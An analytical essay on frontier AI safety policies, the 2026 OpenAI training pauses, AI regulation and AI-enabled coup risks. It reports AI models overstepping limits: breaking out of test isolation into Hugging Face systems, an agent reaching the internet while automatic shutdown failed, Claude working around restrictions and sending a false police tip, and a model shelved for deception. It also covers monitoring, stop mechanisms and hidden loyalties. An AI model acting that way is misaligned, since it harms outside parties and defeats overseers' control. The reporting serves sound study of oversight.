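Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop training or deploying those models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always included an exception to its restrictions, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if any other developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic also promised to press the American government to act.

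Anthropic's safety policy used to require strong safeguards by default, though the company could lower them if rivals were careless. The February 2026 version sets weaker safeguards by default and promises stronger ones only if rivals are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead. It also makes security against leading state agencies, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had.

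Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that misalignment risks were acceptable. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but wrote that it was becoming hard to be sure. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not abandoned the analysis, but it no longer had to make the full case.

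Anthropic said it rewrote its rules because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and no single company could achieve some of the safeguards it expected to need. RAND had described its security level 5 as not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

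The earlier worked example of a leader's delay only partly supports this argument. In that example, a company with a three-month lead gained almost nothing by waiting, but the example assumed that the rival's AI was more dangerous than the company's own. If both start at a 30 percent risk, the best delay is about six weeks and lowers the total risk by 3.3 percentage points. The case against pausing alone therefore depends heavily on the belief that competitors are more dangerous, a judgment Anthropic is making about its own competitors.

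### What each company may do if a rival is careless

Anthropic's current policy includes three promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
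- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises don't cover the most likely situation. Several companies are close together in late 2026, so Anthropic can't show that it is alone in the lead, and one careless company among them is enough to release it from its promise to match the others. Anthropic then has to explain its decision but doesn't have to wait. If the explanation depends heavily on the risks that other companies already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report.

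Under its published rules, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

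The last condition provides less protection than it appears to. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 30 percent. The company could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 31 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI judges that too, and it can more easily argue that a change does no harm once a dangerous model is freely available. A release like GLM-5.3, whose refusals usually failed in tests, could prompt that argument.

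Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole field, because they do little good if only one company adopts them. It says its decision to adopt them may depend on whether other companies do. That gives it at least as much freedom as OpenAI, and it doesn't provide a comparable list of conditions.

### Do these clauses empty the commitment?

Critics argue that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a company behind its competitors. A company that may continue whenever a competitor is careless has promised to be careful only when it has little to lose by doing so.

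Critics also accuse Anthropic of letting people believe it had promised more. One wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic staff about the policy, they called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. He thinks flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle.

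Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected it to upset some people. In his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the new policy, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. His argument defends Anthropic against the charge of breaking the letter of its policy, but does much less to answer the people its own staff had reassured.

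Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A company that still promises to pause has a reason to deny that it has reached a threshold, or to claim that its own models add little to the danger. They would rather it admit that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead. But they also think a pause would have been a stronger warning than any report, and they worry that other companies will weaken their rules without adding similar reports. They suggest promises Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability.

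Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not treat as binding. Such goals can still lead to real work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on October 6. But Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and graded the result itself, and the goal would not delay any model.

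### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two years' worth in one year. For example, if the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months of introducing it. In July it specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

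The measured acceleration was very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported a factor of less than two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluated the company's research speed, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not. METR agreed that these models posed little risk of catastrophe.

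On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's news or on its policy page, and too little published evidence for outsiders to check the forecast.

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to put the matching safeguards in place or pause, unless it used its exception for when rivals were careless. The measures it plans under the current policy don't require it to stop training. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review.

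The episode somewhat supports Williams and Freund's argument about honesty, since Anthropic declared the threshold met within nine months of dropping the promise to pause. But the declaration had much milder consequences for the company than it once would have, and securities law gave it a separate reason not to hide the news from investors.

Anthropic nevertheless announced on November 30 that it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks to improve security, and Amodei said the delay could continue if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as a pause in general release, which would not by itself stop the company from using new models internally.

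The published policy does not appear to have required this delay, although since April it has explicitly said that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this, but not always. A voluntary delay does show caution, but outsiders cannot rely on it as they could on a binding rule, because the company can end it at any time.

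### Which promises does the law back?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, send state officials summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on frameworks and incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and companies can sign a code of practice to show how they meet those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

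| Law | In force | Main test for the strictest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A frontier developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
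| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Those audits could matter more than the fines, because outsiders currently check little of what companies report about themselves.

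The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

The law also does not directly enforce most of the promises described above. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties in California and Europe, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. California requires a company to follow its framework, but breaking a promise found only in its voluntary policy does not necessarily violate that rule. The company could still break the law by making false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

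OpenAI's legal framework is broader in some ways than its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. It covers harmful manipulation. It also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework addresses risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the legal framework mainly covers released models. It applies to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

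### What the law leaves to the company

No American state sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training. In California, the company sets its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also weaken its safety framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but has much less power to act if the framework itself is weak.

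The European code comes closest to a legal duty to stop. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, but must justify the definition to regulators, who can demand information and impose fines. OpenAI's legal framework follows this approach, with the company promising not to release a model if it judges the remaining risk too high.

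Amodei now wants federal law to go further by placing outside evaluators inside companies and limiting the speed of AI development. He also argues that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Courts could then judge a company's safeguards after a disaster even if the company had followed all its own rules. But after a catastrophe on the scale these policies are meant to prevent, a ruling would come too late for the victims, and the damages could be more than any company could pay.

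## What happened when OpenAI slowed its development in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, put its largest planned run on hold and dropped a release, all without any promise that its rivals would slow down too. Its experience is more useful than Anthropic's six-week delay, which is still under way, so nobody can judge its effects yet.

### The Hugging Face incident

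In July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to, into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

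Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also had tools that could detect what a model intended to do. According to the journalist 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Pachocki admitted that the company had not used them on this test because it underestimated the system.

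After the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed the other projects one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others had to wait for changes.

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Safety rules that apply only to releases would not have prevented any of it.

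### The August pause

On August 7, OpenAI announced another reason for caution: after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, was Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra wherever security fell short of a stricter standard. Work that met the standard continued, with AI monitors watching for risky actions. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

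This is the only decision in the episode that clearly began with a published capability threshold. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met the threshold, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra was its first model to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Waiting for certainty would have meant three and a half more weeks of work under weaker security.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the larger slowdown, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems, test them against attack and monitor more of its training.

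Some of this work had already resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run had not. OpenAI first wanted evidence from smaller runs about how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra projects also had to wait to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

杨 reports that Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was still far from back to normal. Yet ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a more powerful model.

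### Astra's release and the September pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards soon after confirming the Critical rating. The model led the Epoch Capabilities Index until November, so OpenAI held first place despite the August pause. Sam Altman had said in August that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

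In the next incident, on September 20, an AI agent in training was working on a research question when it gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run did not shut down automatically, as it should have, and that someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

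OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. Its released products stayed on sale. Before restarting, it wanted to confirm that its repairs worked and to test them against further attacks. It abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with better alignment training.

OpenAI used a large amount of computing power to run AI agents that attacked its own training environment to find other weaknesses. It then fixed the ones they found, tightened its network limits and informed its suppliers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). The pause ended on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 23, and OpenAI's disclosure of a flaw in widely used software.

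The two incidents suggest that the August changes helped. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the Hugging Face breach, but its monitoring system detected the September agent within minutes, and that agent did far less harm. However, the agent still escaped after two months of work on containment, and the shutdown did not work.

### A skipped release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

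OpenAI stopped only this one model. Its *Safety* page lists publications on an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (October 7), GPT-6.1 Terra (October 26) and GPT-6 Cyber (November 5). In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead of the shelved model. AISI's comparison with GPT-6 Astra showed that the abilities that had prompted the caution in August were still growing quickly.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that a better score on the same alignment tests would not be enough to show that OpenAI had solved the problem. Training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place, so he wanted evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests.

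### The new rules

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table follows 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored |
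| Internal deployment | Staff do real work with it, and it can reach the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, simulated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious accounts | None |

OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training. A model in training has not finished its safety training, and it takes far more actions than people can review. It may also work in a very large group, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. But models trained offline probably get less realistic practice at tasks that need the live internet.

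A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It works whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a concern. If the alert was among the most serious, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so a decision could take an hour. OpenAI now stops work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which would remove most of that delay. But September's incident also called for an automatic stop, so the mechanism needs regular drills, preferably with outside observers.

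The most ambitious change concerns safety cases, which developers have mostly discussed as a condition for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

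In a safety case for training, a developer could argue, for example, that a model that tried to leave its environment would fail, or that staff would stop it before it did serious harm. The September incident weakens both arguments for the systems OpenAI had then. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that nobody predicted. For now, it is promising better documentation, which is useful but does not yet prove that a run is safe.

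OpenAI also decides whether the paperwork is good enough, as it does under the Preparedness Framework.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the *inference* (the running of models) it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between projects. With a fixed supply of computing power, the company gets about 17 percent less monitored work done, because work that used 100 units now needs 120. The effect on its research as a whole depends on how much of the research it monitors. If monitored inference used a quarter of all research computing, monitoring would use another 5 percent of the total. That is about the largest slowdown Clymer would accept before AI starts to speed up research dramatically.

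The security work also set OpenAI back in ways that are harder to measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and in August its leaders had no estimate of how long the delays would be. The company moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring. It also had to abandon one training run and had no new flagship model to sell in October.

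The slowdown came at a bad time for OpenAI financially. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

### Did OpenAI really slow down for safety?

In August, some online critics suspected that the slowdown was marketing. Others thought safety could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a slowdown for safety from one caused by a failed run. They also asked what evidence outsiders would see that OpenAI's security work was complete.

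The bad-run theory does not fit August well, because the model that followed set a record. Marketing does not explain September well either, because a company trying to look responsible would be unlikely to announce that its model had got onto the internet and that the automatic shutdown had failed. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported it but noted that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

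Outside checks have been partial. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period included many of the key events, but not the June 27 warning or the decision to carry on. Other companies may learn the most from that decision, since it was the first chance to prevent the breach.

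Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield doubted that talk of slowing down achieves much. He said that the more AI companies talk about it, "the less change we see", and he wanted governments to set enforceable limits. OpenAI released two flagship models within about three months of announcing its slowdown, which gives his view some support. But the pauses also led to changes that outlasted them, including offline training and much wider monitoring.

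### What happens when one company pauses

OpenAI made its decisions alone, but it was not the only company to restrict its own work. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

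Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police said it was "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Anthropic's suspension was narrower than OpenAI's pauses. It stopped evaluations from using the live internet but did not stop training, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 a month later. There is no sign that Anthropic acted because OpenAI had slowed down. Both companies were reacting to similar failures in their own systems.

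Other developers kept releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12. These releases were probably not attempts to exploit OpenAI's pauses, because such models take months to train.

OpenAI lost almost no measurable ground on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra, released after the August pause, beat June's Claude Fable 5 by eight points and stayed in front until Fable 5.2 passed it on November 9. By November 17, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, so OpenAI was clearly behind for about a week. It might have stayed in front if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra.

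The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all development. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the score would rise about one point in 25 days, or about two at the pace Anthropic set between June and November. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from the effects of other factors, such as when a company chooses to release a model. At the same rates, a six-month pause would mean missing a gain of roughly 7 to 16 points, more than the five-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in early November.

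The damage to a company's competitive position would probably also grow faster than the length of the pause. A company with a three-month lead that stops for 25 days uses up less than a third of that lead and is still ahead when it resumes. If it stops for six months, it resumes three months behind, and by then customers may have signed contracts elsewhere and researchers may have left. Rivals would also be unlikely to change their training plans over a two-week pause, but in six months they could raise money and buy chips, or negotiate.

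It is not yet fully known even how much the 2026 pauses set OpenAI back. GPT-6 Astra was already far along when the August pause began, so its release is little evidence of what OpenAI gave up. If Altman was right, the delay will show up in later models, some of which may not come out until 2027.

OpenAI paused for a few weeks at a time, fixed serious problems and was still among the leaders in November, so competition is a poor excuse for refusing a pause of that length. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pauses hurt it competitively and argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, which is part of its case for limits that every leading company would share. A lone company could plausibly lose ground during a pause of several months, but OpenAI's own experience is not good evidence of this.

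## What would stop the leader from using its AI to take power?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic limited what outsiders could do with new models and what the models could do by themselves, but they did little to limit the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's six-week delay may even extend the period when only insiders can use its newest model.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and technicians to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation for a company's executives, a head of state, or both working together.

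### How a few people could do it

The simplest danger is that AI systems replace the people who might have refused to help a leader take power. A ruler whose drones and police robots obey only him doesn't need the army's consent. A plot is also easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, a plot of 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 95 percent chance.

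A model could also have a hidden loyalty to one person while behaving normally in tests and daily use. If AI systems build their own successors, they could pass this loyalty on. Governments and armies that bought the later models would then depend on systems that secretly serve that person.

A few insiders could also have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match, in areas such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Automated research could greatly widen this gap. If a company with a three-month lead starts doing research ten times as fast as its rival, three months later it will be 30 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace.

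Today's models can't replace an army or a civil service. A hidden loyalty is the more urgent worry, because someone could plant one in a model long before AI is powerful enough for a coup.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* thought an attempted human takeover would be more likely to help misaligned AI than to prevent an AI takeover. The plotters have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily have people supervise it while it does so. If the AI then handed the power back to them, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked, but they would find out only after taking the risk.

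### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and apply them to their own staff and government customers. They recommend that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that security protect models against tampering by senior insiders as well as by thieves. They also want developers to publish what their models can do and how people inside the company use them, and to share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups.

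Governments should require these measures and supervise the leading projects closely. They should also make sure that no single official controls enough military AI to stage a coup, for example by buying it from more than one developer.

A rule trained into the public version of a model isn't enough, because developers keep other versions with fewer safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who can use those versions without a second person's approval has an assistant that may refuse very little. Requiring two or three approvals would slow some research, but it would be much less of a burden than the isolation that level 5 security requires.

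Sharing capabilities is harder to reconcile with security, since every additional group with access is another target for thieves. It also conflicts with giving dangerous models to vetted defenders first. But a court or legislature only needs a model good enough to examine what the executive branch and the developer are doing with theirs, and that model doesn't have to be able to break into networks.

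### The conflict over obedience

Karnofsky and Bowman both hoped for corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. A fully corrigible model would obey its developer completely. This lowers the risk of AI takeover, but it also makes the model more useful to anyone who wants to use it to take power.

| How the model responds to its developer | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of human takeover |
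|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Lower: people can correct its faults | Higher: it never refuses |
| Acts on its own values | Higher: if the values are wrong, it may resist correction | Lower if the values are right: it may refuse or fight back |
| Accepts correction, but refuses to help anyone seize power | Low, if it only refuses and never resists | Lower, until somebody retrains it |

The essay *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that an AI's complete obedience is most valuable to the worst person who might give it orders. Adding a rule against clearly unethical orders makes the obedience conditional, and somebody then has to choose the conditions. An AI can refuse a dictator only if it can recognize legitimate government and tell when someone is abusing it. The essay concludes that an AI that can judge this well is already aligned enough to govern.

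This conclusion goes too far. A conscript can know that he shouldn't fire on a peaceful crowd without being fit to run the country. Refusing takes less judgment than governing, and a wrong refusal usually does less damage than a wrong action.

The difference between refusing and resisting matters because AI systems can mistake legitimate work for part of a power grab. Suppose they do a million tasks a day for a government and make this mistake on one in a thousand. If they only refuse, officials have 1,000 tasks a day to reassign or explain. If they respond with leaks or sabotage, the government can't function, and nobody could safely correct the systems' judgment.

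If a model refuses but accepts retraining, the people it refused may be the ones who retrain it. Its refusal then delays them and perhaps leaves a record. Whether it does more depends on who else has to approve the retraining.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic chose a compromise of this kind. Its constitution, a document it uses to train Claude, compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution adds, in a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether the people involved use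 a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) permits Claude to object, but not to use deceit or sabotage to escape correction. It also prohibits Claude from pursuing hidden agendas or favoring Anthropic's interests when helping users. These instructions conflict with any hidden loyalty, but they can't prove that a particular model has none. Anthropic concedes that Claude typically can't verify what people tell it about themselves, which is a serious limit when Claude must judge whether an order is lawful. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, so specialized ones may follow other rules.

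OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. Its models put the company's top-level rules first, then its other instructions, then those of businesses that build on the models, then those of users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used, and rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision left these red lines unchanged. The revision also added a section telling models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag evidence that someone has compromised the oversight.

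OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. This guards against an AI that overrules people for their own good. It also means that preventing a power grab depends more on OpenAI's red lines, which are less explicit than Anthropic's about what a model should do if its own maker is seizing power.

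Both companies can rewrite these rules. OpenAI's top-level instructions come only from OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document doesn't establish who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that calling the document a constitution risks obscuring who holds the power to shape Claude and who is accountable for it. They have a point, because a national constitution is supposed to bind the people who govern, and amending it usually takes more than their own consent. Anthropic is right to keep a document this new easy to change, but it could still require an outside body's approval for changes to the few rules that limit Anthropic.

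### Plans in which the leader stops its rivals

Some safety plans would have a well-meaning leader do things that look much like a power grab. The *AI 2040* roadmap has three such endings: regulation, outrunning every competitor, and sabotage.

Regulation has the best claim to legitimacy, because elected governments make the laws, courts can review them, and voters can change their minds. But the roadmap's options include a law that bars everyone except the leader from building advanced AI, which would turn a temporary lead into a legal monopoly. A good test of such a proposal is whether the leader would accept the same law if it were in second place. A common safety standard could pass that test, unlike a license for one company. Domestic regulation alone isn't enough, though, because neither kind of law would bind a company in another country.

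Outrunning everyone requires no new law or attack. If the leader's AI is safe and stays far enough ahead, it can defend the world against worse systems, as Karnofsky hoped would happen in his second phase. But the leader must keep accelerating when it would most like to slow down. Other countries also can't tell a protective lead from a bid for permanent dominance, and the leader's promises won't reassure them, because the next chief executive or president could break them. A government that expects to be powerless in a year has a reason to attack now, like the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

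The argument for sabotage is that a cyberattack on a data center does little harm compared with a catastrophe that kills everyone. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a partial precedent. It set Iran's nuclear program back but didn't end it, and the worm spread to computers in other countries. A leader that relied on sabotage would probably have to repeat it, with less surprise each time.

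The leader would also have to trust its own estimate of the danger its rival poses. Suppose it thinks the rival's launch has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing the launch. Sabotage would then seem to reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. If the true risk is only 10 percent, sabotage reduces it by just 5 points, and a 10 percent chance of starting an equally catastrophic war would make the attack a bad mistake.

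A private company that did this would be committing a crime, and the country it attacked might well hold the company's government responsible. The roadmap mentions planting secret loyalties in competitors' AI, which is one of the methods Davidson and colleagues warn about. A company that had learned to do this abroad could do it at home. A leader can ask its government to act against a dangerous project, but it shouldn't build the means to do so on its own authority.

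OpenAI's leaders publicly reject domination by a few. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises that the company will resist the concentration of power and wants democratic processes, not just AI companies, to make the key decisions. In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. They also plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

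Wide access helps, but a customer with a subscription still has less power than someone who directs a company's data centers and unreleased models. In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki expect that AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The company's leaders would then need the cooperation of fewer people.

### Who can stop the company's leaders?

OpenAI provided the clearest test of whether a board can restrain an AI developer. In its 2018 charter, the company wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Euronews, *OpenAI just changed its principals*, 2026). A nonprofit board had the power to enforce that mission. In November 2023 it dismissed OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed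 him lost their seats.

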